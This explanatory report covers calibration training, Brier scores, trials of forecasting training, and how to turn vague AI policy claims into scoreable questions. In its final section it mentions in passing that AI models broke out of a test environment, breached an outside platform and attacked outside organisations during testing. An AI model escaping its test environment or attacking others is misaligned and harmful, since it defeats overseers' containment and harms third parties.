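# Calibration training and prediction track records for AI governance judgment

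## What calibration and scored predictions measure

Calibration training is practice in assigning probabilities to one's beliefs and then checking how often the beliefs turn out to be true. To build a prediction track record, a person or team writes down probabilities for real events, waits months or years for the outcomes, and scores the whole set. Both methods developed mostly in weather forecasting and the psychology of judgment. They matter to people who advise governments, companies and funders on artificial intelligence because advisers seldom learn from their ordinary work whether a judgment was right.

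Suppose an adviser tells a minister that an AI bill will "probably" pass this year, and the bill then dies in committee. The adviser can fairly reply that "probably" never meant "certainly". If the bill had passed, the adviser would have counted the prediction as a success. Because the prediction is compatible with both outcomes, the adviser can't learn anything from either one.

The minister may also have heard a different number from the one the adviser had in mind. Kucharski's *CAPphrase* contains answers from an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people put percentages on 19 phrases such as "probable". *Tidy Tuesday* (Thimons, 2026) reports a median of 75% for "probable" in these data, with the middle 80% of answers running from 60% to 85%, a fairly narrow range for such phrases. For "realistic possibility", the middle 80% of answers runs from 25% to 80%. *The Definition of Some Estimative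 Expressions* (Wark) describes an older CIA survey that also found general agreement on "probable" and much disagreement on other expressions.

People who agree on a text can still mean different things by it. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls a 1951 American intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The State Department's planners took the phrase to mean much lower odds, and the board members who approved the wording had meant anything from 20% to 80%.

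Giving a number removes the ambiguity, but a single outcome still can't show whether the forecast was wrong. If the adviser had said 75% and the bill had failed, the forecast could still have been right, since events with a 75% chance fail to happen one time in four. Checking probabilities requires many forecasts.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a calibrated adviser gives many bills a 70% chance of passing, about 70% of them pass. An overconfident adviser gives probabilities too close to 0% or 100%, and an underconfident one gives probabilities too close to 50%. In *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, written for the Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser (2016) writes that untrained people are usually overconfident, and that what they say with 90% confidence might be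 true only 70% of the time.

Discrimination, which many papers call "resolution", is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. A person can have calibration without discrimination, or the reverse. For example, two advisers might estimate the probability that each of ten AI bills will pass, and then five pass and five fail.

- Ada said 50% for all ten. Half of them passed, so Ada is perfectly calibrated. A minister who wanted to know which bills to prepare for would have got nothing from Ada.
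- Ben said 90% for each of the five that passed and 70% for each of the five that failed. Ben separated the two groups without a mistake, yet none of the bills at 70% passed, so the numbers themselves are badly off.

Ada's kind of success is easy to achieve. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) points out that calibrated forecasts are simple to produce if they don't have to carry any information.

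Ben's pattern appears in real records. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 forecasts of rain. It rained 7% of the time when the stated chance was under 20%, and half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more. The forecasts separated wetter occasions from drier ones, and Brier advised keeping their ordering and adjusting the stated probabilities.

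### The Brier score

Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, also proposed the score that most forecasting studies now use. In its common modern form it is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

An adviser who gives a bill a 70% chance of passing scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it passes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it fails. Lower scores are better, with 0 being perfect and 1 the worst possible. Always saying 50% scores 0.25. Squaring penalizes misplaced confidence heavily. Moving from 70% to 90% lowers the score by 0.08 if the bill passes but raises it by 0.32 if the bill fails.

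An adviser who believes 70% can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 by saying so. Announcing either 90% or 50% would give a worse average of 0.25, and any other number would also do worse than 70%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule with this property strictly proper. A rule that used the plain gap without squaring it would not be strictly proper, because the same adviser would do best by announcing 100%.

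Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes, "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score for a yes-or-no question. It runs from 0 to 2, and always saying 50% scores 0.50. Many studies still use it. A published score of 0.30 is therefore respectable on the original scale, but on the modern one it is worse than always saying 50%, which scores 0.25. Readers should find out what a constant 50% would have scored before interpreting a published figure. Scores in this report are on the 0-to-1 scale unless otherwise stated.

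### Splitting the score into three parts

Ada and Ben have the same Brier score. Ada earns 0.25 on every bill. Ben earns 0.01 on each bill that passed and 0.49 on each that failed, which also averages 0.25. One number has covered up two opposite problems, and a standard piece of algebra recovers them:

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

To work it out, put forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Then calculate the parts as follows.

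- Miscalibration: for each group, take the gap between the stated probability and the share of events that happened, and square it. Average over all the forecasts.
- Discrimination: for each group, take the gap between the share that happened and the base rate (here, the share of all ten bills that passed), and square it. Average over all the forecasts.
- Uncertainty: multiply the base rate by one minus the base rate.

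The table adds a third adviser, Cleo, who gave five bills an 80% chance of passing and another five a 20% chance. Four of the first five passed, and one of the second five did.

| Adviser | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cleo | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Miscalibration is the part a learner can correct with arithmetic. If a long record shows that the learner's "90%" predictions come true 75% of the time, the learner can start writing 75% whenever they would have written 90%. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* describes the miscalibration term as the difference between the score a forecaster actually got and the score the same forecasts would have earned after that relabelling. Ben's relabelled forecasts would be 100% and 0%, with a perfect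 score, but ten bills are too few to justify such extreme forecasts.

Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, note that statistical correction can always fix calibration in principle but can never improve discrimination. Correcting Ada's ten identical forecasts would not help her tell the bills apart. For that, she needs to know more about the bills, such as who sponsors them, which committee chair dislikes them, and what happened to similar ones. Muehlhauser reports a common hypothesis that calibration training mainly helps calibration, while knowledge of the subject helps discrimination. He finds it plausible, though the literature is thin.

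The uncertainty part depends only on the questions, not the forecaster. It is largest when the base rate is 50% and shrinks as outcomes become lopsided. Suppose one AI bill in ten passes in a legislature, and an adviser forecasts 10% for every bill. The adviser's expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, far better than Cleo's 0.16, even though the adviser cannot tell one bill from another. For this reason, NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, warns in its teaching slides against comparing Brier scores across different samples, and Gneiting and Raftery regard scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. A partial remedy is to report the proportional improvement over always quoting the base rate. Cleo's improvement is 36%, and the adviser's is zero.

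The split has weaknesses that matter for a small, mixed set of AI policy questions. In *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, Merkle and Hartman (2018) point out that it usually requires rounding forecasts into groups, that its estimates are biased, and that better calibration tends to go with worse discrimination. They also argue that a base rate means little across questions on unrelated topics, because it depends on which answer the question-writer happened to list first.

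Rewording yes-or-no questions can change the split, though the total score stays the same. For example, an adviser gives each of twenty of those long-shot bills a 10% chance of passing, and two pass. If half the questions are reworded as "Will this bill fail?", with one of the two successful bills in each half, the adviser's forecasts become 10% on ten questions and 90% on the other ten. The Brier score stays at 0.09, but the base rate of "yes" rises from 10% to 50% and discrimination rises from 0 to 0.16, though the adviser knows nothing new. The split is therefore most trustworthy on a run of similar questions with consistent wording.

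### Why experience in AI policy teaches poorly

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) explains when an adviser can reasonably hope to learn all this from years in the job, without scoring. Kahneman had spent a career documenting intuitive errors, and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions fast without comparing options, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer cues that reliably go with outcomes, and the person must have had long practice in it, with quick and unequivocal feedback.

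*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) lists meteorologists, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers as people who get regular, clear feedback and are well calibrated in their own fields.

AI policy gives advisers much less to learn from. An adviser may see only a handful of major AI laws go from draft to enforcement. The effects of a licensing rule can take years to appear, and by then the technology has changed and the adviser may have changed jobs. Above all, nobody sees what would have happened under a different policy. If a government requires safety tests and no serious accident follows, the adviser who recommended the tests still doesn't know whether they prevented one.

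Advice can also change the outcomes used to judge it. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which spread the disease and made every hunch come true. An adviser's warning can have the reverse effect. If legislators soften a bill because of the warning and the harm never occurs, no one can tell from the record whether the warning was wise or groundless.

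Kahneman and Klein describe the environment for long-term political forecasts as, to a good approximation, "zero-validity", meaning that outcomes are effectively unpredictable. They add that a feeling of confidence is no guide to accuracy, partly because people can be skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. A legislative adviser may become good at predicting vote counts, where results are frequent and clear, and then feel just as confident predicting a law's economic effects ten years on, where the adviser has never had feedback.

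Scored predictions supply the missing feedback, at least on questions that close soon, but they can't supply the other condition, usable cues. If a ten-year outcome has no such cues, scoring won't improve discrimination, and the most a forecaster can learn is to stay close to the base rate, which is still worth learning. The case for keeping score is strongest for questions about outcomes weeks or months away, such as committee votes, publication dates and enforcement actions. Kahneman and Klein's pessimism about long-range politics is not a reason to avoid scoring these.

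### The parts of policy judgment

Predicting is one part of an adviser's work. Policy judgment, the skill of choosing what to recommend, has at least five parts, and a forecast score measures some of them better than others.

| Part | An example from AI policy | Does a forecast score touch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the problem | Whether to spend the year on chip exports or on incident reporting | No. Scoring begins once somebody has chosen the question |
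| Finding options | Thinking of a reporting rule that small firms could afford to follow | No |
| Predicting effects | Whether firms will comply within a year of the rule taking effect | Yes, for the option the government adopts |
| Weighing values | How much delay to useful products a given cut in risk is worth | No |
| Timing the advice | Whether to publish before or after the committee hearing | In part. The hearing date is a scoreable question, the choice to wait is not |

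Scores cover only part of an adviser's judgment, even about a policy's effects. A recommendation depends on comparing what will happen if the government acts with what will happen if it does not. Muehlhauser likewise lists the results of making a grant and of not making it among the judgments a funder depends on. Each is a conditional forecast, a probability that assumes some other event or policy occurs. Only one of the two conditions occurs, so only one of the forecasts can be scored. An adviser can therefore have an excellent score on adopted policies and be badly wrong about what the rejected ones would have done.

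The average also counts every question equally. A 70% forecast that turns out wrong scores 0.49 whether the bill renames an advisory board or sets up a licensing regime for the largest models. An adviser can therefore build a good record on questions that no decision depended on.

In psychology, Mellers and colleagues similarly treat agreement with what happened as one standard of good judgment among several. Another is coherence, meaning that a person's judgments obey the rules of logic and probability. Their study gave other kinds of reasoning tasks to superforecasters, roughly the most accurate 2% each year in the Good Judgment Project's forecasting tournaments. A Brier score measures agreement with outcomes, and researchers still dispute how far skill at that amounts to good judgment in general.

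## Calibration exercises and what trials of them found

An adviser who starts scoring forecasts today may wait months for the first result. A calibration exercise avoids the wait by using questions with known answers, such as ones about geography or history. The learner answers from memory, states how sure they are, and finds out within minutes whether they were right.

### What happens in a session

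Most exercises mix two kinds of question. For a true/false question, the learner decides whether a statement is true and gives a confidence between 50%, which is a guess, and 100%. The scale starts at 50% because anyone who gives a statement a 30% chance of being true should answer "false" with 70% confidence. For a range question, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth, the learner gives a low and a high figure, and should be 90% sure that the answer lies between them.

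Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, describe a commercial version in detail. The firm Hubbard Decision Research sells an online course of three to four hours in which learners take each question through four steps:

1. Make a first estimate. For a range, start absurdly wide and then narrow it. The course warns that most people who start narrow don't widen enough.
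2. Apply the equivalent-bet test, explained below.
3. Assume that the answer is wrong and explain why. Klein, Kahneman's co-author on intuition, devised this step and calls it a premortem. Someone estimating the population of Toronto might realise that they know little about the city, and widen the range.
4. Adjust for the errors that earlier rounds revealed.

The equivalent-bet test checks a learner's stated confidence by offering a choice between two games. Suppose a learner claims to be 80% sure of an answer. Game A pays $1,000 if the answer is right. Game B pays $1,000 if a spinning wheel with an 80% chance of winning comes up. A learner who prefers the wheel is less than 80% sure and should lower the number, while one who prefers to bet on the answer should raise it. The learner repeats the choice until the two games seem equally good.

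For a range, the learner checks each end separately. A 90% range leaves a 5% chance that the answer is below the low figure and a 5% chance that it is above the high one, so the learner should be 95% sure of each end. This time the wheel stays at 95% and the learner adjusts the figure.

After each round, learners see the right answers and how their results compare with their stated confidence, then do another round. The course has six tests, with 100 true/false questions and 100 range questions in all.

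None of the trials below tested the equivalent bet or the premortem separately, so their results don't show how much either contributes. Kelly and Mandel note that a related technique, asking people to consider alternatives to their best guess, has had little support.

### One round in numbers

Suppose that an adviser called Dana answers ten true/false questions.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers expected | Right answers | Sum of squared gaps |
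|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 70% | 2 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 3 | 2.7 | 2 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Total | 10 | 7.6 | 6 | 2.82 |

Dana's average confidence was 76%, but only 60% of the answers were right, so Dana was overconfident by 16 percentage points. The Brier score is 2.82 / 10 = 0.282, which is worse than the 0.25 Dana would have scored by saying 50% every time. The one wrong answer at 90% added 0.81, more than a quarter of the 2.82 total.

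If Dana had moved every number halfway towards 50%, turning 90% into 70% and 100% into 75%, the same ten answers would have scored 0.243, an improvement that would have required no extra knowledge.

Ten questions are too few to show that Dana is overconfident, though. A calibrated person who gave the same ten confidences would get six or fewer right about one time in five by chance. Range questions reveal a problem faster. If Dana also gave ten 90% ranges and only five contained the answer, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, because a calibrated person would get five or fewer in only about one of every 600 sets of ten.

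Even a test of 20 ranges can miss moderate overconfidence. The Hubbard course teaches that fewer than 14 hits out of 20 probably means overconfidence, and that calibrated people typically get 17 to 19. But someone whose "90%" ranges contain the answer only 75% of the time would still get at least 14 hits nearly four times in five. Learners should therefore combine the results of several rounds before drawing conclusions.

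### Two kinds of feedback

Outcome feedback gives learners the right answers and their total score. For example, Dana learns that Shakespeare was born in 1564 and that the score was six out of ten. Performance feedback describes the learner's pattern of error, such as Dana expecting 7.6 right answers and getting six. This shows Dana whether to raise or lower future confidence estimates, which a patient learner could also work out from the right answers.

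Research on whether performance feedback or outcome feedback improves calibration is mixed. Kelly and Mandel list several studies in which performance feedback improved calibration and two in which it did not. They found some support for outcome feedback, but in one study it pushed people from overconfidence into underconfidence, and in another it encouraged hindsight bias, the feeling of having known the answer all along.

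The strongest evidence against relying on feedback alone comes from *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025). In two experiments, with 610 and 871 participants, people picked the more populous of two urban areas and said how confident they were. A control group got no training. A second group learned after each question whether they had been right, and after each block of questions what percentage they had got right. A third group also got a score for each answer and, after each block, a report of their overall overconfidence or underconfidence. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration.

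These experiments used a score from a family of rules that Greenberg (2018) designed to be intuitive for learners, described in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*. An easily understood score was evidently not enough. Martin and Mandel point out that successful methods usually involve intensive sessions with experienced facilitators, which are hard to offer to many people.

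### Teaching people to be less sure

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tried something that took much less effort than a course. The study surveyed 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who were studying at four military colleges between 2015 and 2023. About a quarter were civilians. Each judged 30 to 40 statements, mostly about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. They made 63,130 assessments in total.

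The officials were severely overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true about 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, almost the same as Dana's, and 68% of them scored worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. They tended to give higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, but their miscalibration cancelled out the benefit.

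Friedman gave 689 of the officials, chosen at random, extra material before they began. It included a graph of earlier groups' overconfidence and a statement that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. Reading it took two minutes on average. These officials scored 0.274, against 0.291 for the 643 who didn't see it.

That is an improvement of about 6%, for almost no effort. But a score of 0.274 is still worse than always answering 50%. The officials who read the material also moved only partway toward 50%, with answers averaging 23 percentage points from it, compared with 28 in the control group.

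In Friedman's analysis, 91% of the gain came from the officials' lower certainty, although the margin of error is wide, from 65% to more than 100%. The officials had learned to make their answers less certain, much as Dana could have improved by moving every answer halfway towards 50%.

Friedman could survey each group only once, so the experiment can't show whether the improvement lasted. The officials also took the same kind of test on which earlier groups had been overconfident, so the advice was bound to suit it. Friedman acknowledges that such a warning may prime people briefly rather than give them a lasting skill.

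Lowering confidence helps only people who start out overconfident, and Kelly and Mandel's trial of the Hubbard course shows how it can affect others. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts about a week before the course and again after it, typically within a day or two. Each test had 20 true/false questions and 20 range questions about the populations of large urban areas, and they matched the two sets for difficulty or familiarity.

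The analysts' ranges were much too narrow before the course and improved a great deal, though they were still too narrow afterward. On true/false questions, the analysts started out underconfident, and the course made them more so. Average overconfidence across the two tasks fell from 21 percentage points to 1, but this overstates the improvement because underconfidence on the true/false questions offset the remaining overconfidence in the ranges.

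If the analysts had become better at sensing how much they knew, their confidence should have gone down on the ranges and up on the true/false questions. Those who improved most on one task should also have tended to improve on the other, but the changes were uncorrelated. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered analysts' confidence without making them better at monitoring it.

The trial had no control group, so taking the test a second time could account for some of the change, but the course materials make a general drop in confidence plausible. Learners are told that they will probably be overconfident, and the tables illustrate two degrees of overconfidence but only one of underconfidence. The premortem also pushes confidence down, since learners give only reasons why an answer is wrong.

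### Training people who make real forecasts

Quizzes measure snap judgments about facts, whereas an adviser usually has time to research a forecast. The best evidence on training for researched forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports four yearly tournaments between 2011 and 2015. The team randomly assigned volunteers to either no training or training that took less than an hour, then gave them 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

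The table uses the original Brier scale, on which always saying 50% to a yes-or-no question earns 0.50.

| Year | Untrained: score (people) | Trained: score (people) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 (152) | 0.38 (119) | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 (194) | 0.34 (205) | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 (116) | 0.32 (97) | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 (131) | 0.35 (102) | 7% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 6% to 11%, slightly lower than the yearly results. By either measure, the gain was modest but recurred every year on new questions. On the modern scale, the first year's scores were roughly 0.21 and 0.19.

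The researchers revised the training from year to year. By the third year it covered:

- finding a comparison class, meaning a set of similar past cases, and starting from its base rate
- looking for the right information and updating the forecast when news arrives
- using mathematical and statistical models where they exist
- reviewing past forecasts to learn from mistakes
- choosing questions on which effort is likely to pay off
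- political reasoning: who holds power and what they want, how institutions normally behave, what other observers think, and which surprises could upset the forecast.

Earlier versions also taught forecasters to average several estimates and to watch for common biases, including overconfidence.

Chang and colleagues illustrate the use of comparison classes with Iraq before the 2003 invasion. At the time, about 13% of the world's countries and about 17% of Middle Eastern countries had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An analyst who started from those figures would have needed strong evidence to become nearly certain that Iraq had such weapons, as American policymakers did based on the intelligence. An analyst forecasting whether an AI bill will pass would start from how often similar bills have passed in the same legislature.

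In the fourth year, the researchers asked trained forecasters to tick which principles they had used for each forecast. Forecasts that relied on comparison classes were clearly the best. Their average score, adjusted for question difficulty, was 0.17, against 0.42 for all forecasts with a ticked principle. The political principles, taken together, were not associated with accuracy.

These results are correlations, because forecasters chose which principles to use. People who look for comparison classes may simply be better forecasters. Reviewing past mistakes was correlated with worse accuracy, probably because people review their mistakes after making bad forecasts. A mentor with only an hour should probably start with comparison classes, but the tournaments don't prove that the other principles are useless.

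Some of the gain may also have come from extra effort, since the untrained group had no hour-long activity. In the first year, a different training, which taught a second group to imagine best and worst cases and question their assumptions, improved accuracy by 11%, as much as the probability training did. Chang and colleagues traced part of the benefit in two of the four years to trained people revising their forecasts more often.

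*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) covers the first three years of the same project, with 2,860 forecasters and 344 questions. Because it examines largely the same experiment, it is not an independent confirmation. It compares how sure forecasters were of the outcome they thought most likely with how often that outcome happened. Among people working alone, untrained forecasters were 64.9% sure and right 60.7% of the time, while trained forecasters were 63.5% sure and right 61.5% of the time. Training therefore reduced overconfidence by about half, from 4.3 percentage points to 2.0, and lower confidence accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reduction. Among people working in teams, overconfidence fell from 2.8 points to 0.7.

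Moore and colleagues' untrained forecasters were far less overconfident than Friedman's officials. The volunteers could research each question for weeks, knew they would be scored, and chose which questions to answer. An adviser who does terribly on a quiz may therefore do better on forecasts they have time to research.

Moore and colleagues were surprised that the hour of training reduced overconfidence throughout a forecasting year of about nine months, with no sign of fading. They suspect that regular scores helped preserve the effect.

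Getting scores without training seems to have helped people much less. Chang and colleagues found that in the second year, untrained people who had already forecast for a year scored 0.39, the same as untrained newcomers. Moore and colleagues found that people with two or three years of experience were no better calibrated than people with one. Together with Martin and Mandel's experiments, these findings suggest that learners need some instruction in how to use their results.

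The volunteers in both papers were mostly men, well educated and interested enough in world politics to forecast for months, sometimes for hours a week. Chang and colleagues also included only those who attempted more than 30 questions in a year. The training could have a smaller effect on a busy official who is told to attend a workshop. Everyone in the trained group received all of the training, so neither paper can show which parts produced the effect.

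A smaller trial suggests that shorter training may help too. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Under 30 minutes with the more challenging version of the app modestly reduced overconfidence and improved Brier scores. The exercise was generic, so the students apparently applied some of what they learned to football. But the result comes from comparing statistically matched students, which can't rule out every difference between them, and the researchers call it only a proof of concept. Martin and Mandel's much larger experiments with feedback found no effect, so a short app session can't be relied on to change much.

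### What training changes

Training could improve a forecaster's score by adding knowledge, by making the numbers less extreme, or by making judgments less erratic. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, tried to separate such effects with a statistical model of the Good Judgment Project's data. Their model splits forecasting error into three sources:

- Bias: the forecasts are too high or too low on average. An adviser who overrates the chance of every new law has a bias.
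- Lack of information: the forecasts don't rise and fall enough with what actually happens.
- Noise: the forecasts vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the outcome. An adviser who gives a bill 40% before lunch and 60% afterwards, with no news in between, is adding noise.

Two coin tosses can illustrate the difference between information and noise in forecasts. Suppose that forecasters must give the probability that both tosses will be heads. One forecaster sees the first toss and says 50% after a head and 0% after a tail. Another sees an unrelated toss, mistakes it for the first, and follows the same rule. Their forecasts vary equally, but the first forecaster's variation is information because it correlates with the outcome, while the second's is noise.

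Satopää and colleagues compared trained and untrained individuals on 191 questions, using the forecasts that stood 30 days before each question closed. Training improved on the untrained group's Brier score by 6.2% through less noise, 0.8% through less bias, and 0.0% through more information. In teams, the figures were 10.0%, 0.9% and 1.3%.

The project's researchers designed the training to reduce biases such as neglecting base rates, so they didn't expect noise to matter most. In hindsight, Satopää and colleagues think the result makes sense, because two people who start from the same base rate will give more similar answers than two who start from a hunch. Learning that 95% means odds of 19 to 1, while 90% means only 9 to 1, may also make people choose their numbers more consistently.

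Random error tends to push forecasts too close to 0% or 100%, so the model counts overconfidence as noise and uses "bias" only for forecasts that are too high or too low overall. A fall in noise can therefore mean that people made steadier judgments, wrote down less extreme numbers, or both. The analysis doesn't rule out that training mostly teaches caution.

Moore and colleagues report that the share of correct picks in the tournaments rose from 60.7% to 61.5% after training. Caution alone would not have raised it, because moving a forecast towards 50% on a yes-or-no question doesn't change which outcome the forecaster considers more likely. The rise is small, but it suggests that something improved besides caution.

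Steadier judgment could produce such a rise in discrimination without any new knowledge about the world. When estimates scatter less at random, a forecaster less often ranks an unlikely event above a likely one.

Satopää and colleagues estimated a 52% chance that trained individuals had more information than untrained ones, which is weak evidence that training added knowledge.

By the same model's estimate, removing all noise would cut the untrained individuals' Brier score by about half, so training achieved roughly an eighth of that reduction. No human forecaster can remove all noise, but the estimate suggests that a consistent method deserves as much attention as further research on each question.

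### Choosing an exercise

The trials don't identify a best product, but they do suggest what to look for:

- Performance feedback, broken down by confidence level. A learner who sees only a total can't tell whether the 60%s or the 90%s are at fault.
- Both true/false and range questions. Had Kelly and Mandel used only ranges, the course would have seemed highly effective. Had they used only true/false questions, it would have seemed harmful.
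- Easy questions as well as hard ones. People are most overconfident on hard questions, so an exercise made up entirely of hard ones will teach everyone to be less sure.
- Examples of underconfidence and what it costs.
- Some teaching on base rates, which had the clearest link with accuracy in the tournaments.

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which Muehlhauser wrote, funded a free online application called "Calibrate Your Judgment", which records a learner's performance over time. The funder expected many users to find it the most useful free program available when it came out, but said that someone with a larger budget could make a more engaging one. An online *List of Probability Calibration Exercises* collects about ten alternatives. The training from the tournament's second season, which covers base rates, takes up about 25 pages of Moore and colleagues' supplementary materials.

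A mentor could also write a short set of questions about AI policy, using settled facts such as the dates, thresholds and penalties in existing laws. Learners may find these more engaging than city populations. Ideally, half the group would get each question in reverse. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the opposite. The two average answers should add up to about 100%, but across 280 pairs they added up to 110%, because people tend to believe whatever statement they are shown. Learners who see this in their own group's answers have a good reason to ask both versions of a question before giving a number.

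### Spotting blanket hedging

A learner who lowers every confidence estimate will often get a better score, especially on a hard quiz. The mentor needs to distinguish this from a real improvement in judging what one knows. For example, Eli and Fay each answer 20 easy questions and 20 hard ones, and each gets 95% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones right. Before training, both give estimates of 95% on the easy questions and 80% on the hard ones. Afterwards, Eli lowers every estimate by 15 percentage points, while Fay lowers only the estimates that were too high.

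| Learner | Confidence on easy questions | Confidence on hard questions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, before training | 95% | 80% | 0.164 |
| Eli, after training | 80% | 65% | 0.156 |
| Fay, after training | 95% | 60% | 0.144 |

After the training, Eli says 80% about answers that are right 95% of the time. A minister who hears 80% may pay for a backup plan that isn't needed. A mentor who looked only at Eli's total score would miss this underconfidence and count the training as a success, because the score improved.

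The simplest check for hedging is to score easy and hard questions separately, before and after training. If confidence fell by a similar amount on both, the learner is probably hedging. A second check is to move all the learner's pre-training answers towards 50% by a fixed proportion and score them again. If the learner's new answers to equally difficult questions score no better than these adjusted ones, the training has achieved no more than the adjustment did.

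If an exercise asks for ranges and counts only how many contain the answer, a learner can do well by making them enormous. One of Kelly and Mandel's analysts repeatedly gave city populations well beyond 10 billion, more than the number of people on Earth. The mentor should therefore look at the width of the ranges as well as the number of hits. Greenberg proposes two scoring rules specifically for ranges.

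The mentor should find out how the adviser handles uncertainty at work before prescribing an exercise that lowers confidence. Friedman cites an analysis by Mandel and Barnes of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit, which found that the forecasts were systematically underconfident. Analysts who expect to be blamed for mistakes have a reason to hedge in their reports that they don't have in an anonymous quiz about city populations. The same adviser might therefore be overconfident in the quiz and too timid in a briefing. For someone whose memos already say that everything "may" happen, the most useful exercise could be one with many easy questions, which would teach them to say 95% when they are that confident.

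## Writing AI policy questions that can be scored

Quiz questions come with answers. An adviser who wants to score judgments about AI policy has to write the questions first, and most policy beliefs are too loose to score as they stand. To make one scoreable, the adviser writes down four things before giving a probability:

- the event, described so that a stranger could recognise it
- the date by which it must happen
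- the source that will settle the question
- the rule for odd cases, such as a delay, a change of name or a half-measure.

### Three vague claims, rewritten

The first claim is "Brussels is going to come down hard on the American labs." In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three outside organisations during testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. As of 6 December, the Commission's own position was that it had "only sent requests for information". A scoreable version of the claim is:

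*Will the European Commission announce, on or before 31 January 2027, that it has opened formal proceedings against OpenAI under the EU's AI Act?*

- Source: the press releases on the Commission's website.
- What counts: proceedings against OpenAI alone, or against OpenAI and other companies together.
- What doesn't count: requests for information, news reports that cite unnamed officials, and proceedings under other EU laws.
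- Odd case: if the Commission opens proceedings in January but announces them in February, the answer is no.

The list's detail is useful because the word "investigation" had already proved ambiguous. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating both companies, and Constantin (2026) repeated this in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. An adviser who had predicted "an investigation by the end of the year" could have claimed success that week, and a critic could have replied in December, just as fairly, that no formal investigation existed.

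The second claim is "Congress will finally act on frontier AI." Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three serious bills as of 4 December: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models. An adviser might pick the first and write:

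*Between 3 January and 30 June 2027, will a full House committee vote to send Trahan's FRONTIER Act to the House floor?*

- Source: the bill's page on Congress.gov.
- What counts: any bill that Trahan sponsors and that would let the government block the release of a dangerous model, even under a new title or number.
- What doesn't count: a hearing, or a vote in a subcommittee.
- Odd cases: if the committee removes the blocking power before it votes, the answer is no. If Trahan doesn't reintroduce the bill, the answer is also no.

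The last rule is needed because unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January. The rule about sponsorship is needed because two different bills share the name, so a question about "the FRONTIER Act" could settle as yes on a bill the adviser opposes. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) covers the original FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan as a cosponsor. That bill would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Only a summary was available when Trahan announced her version on 19 November, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

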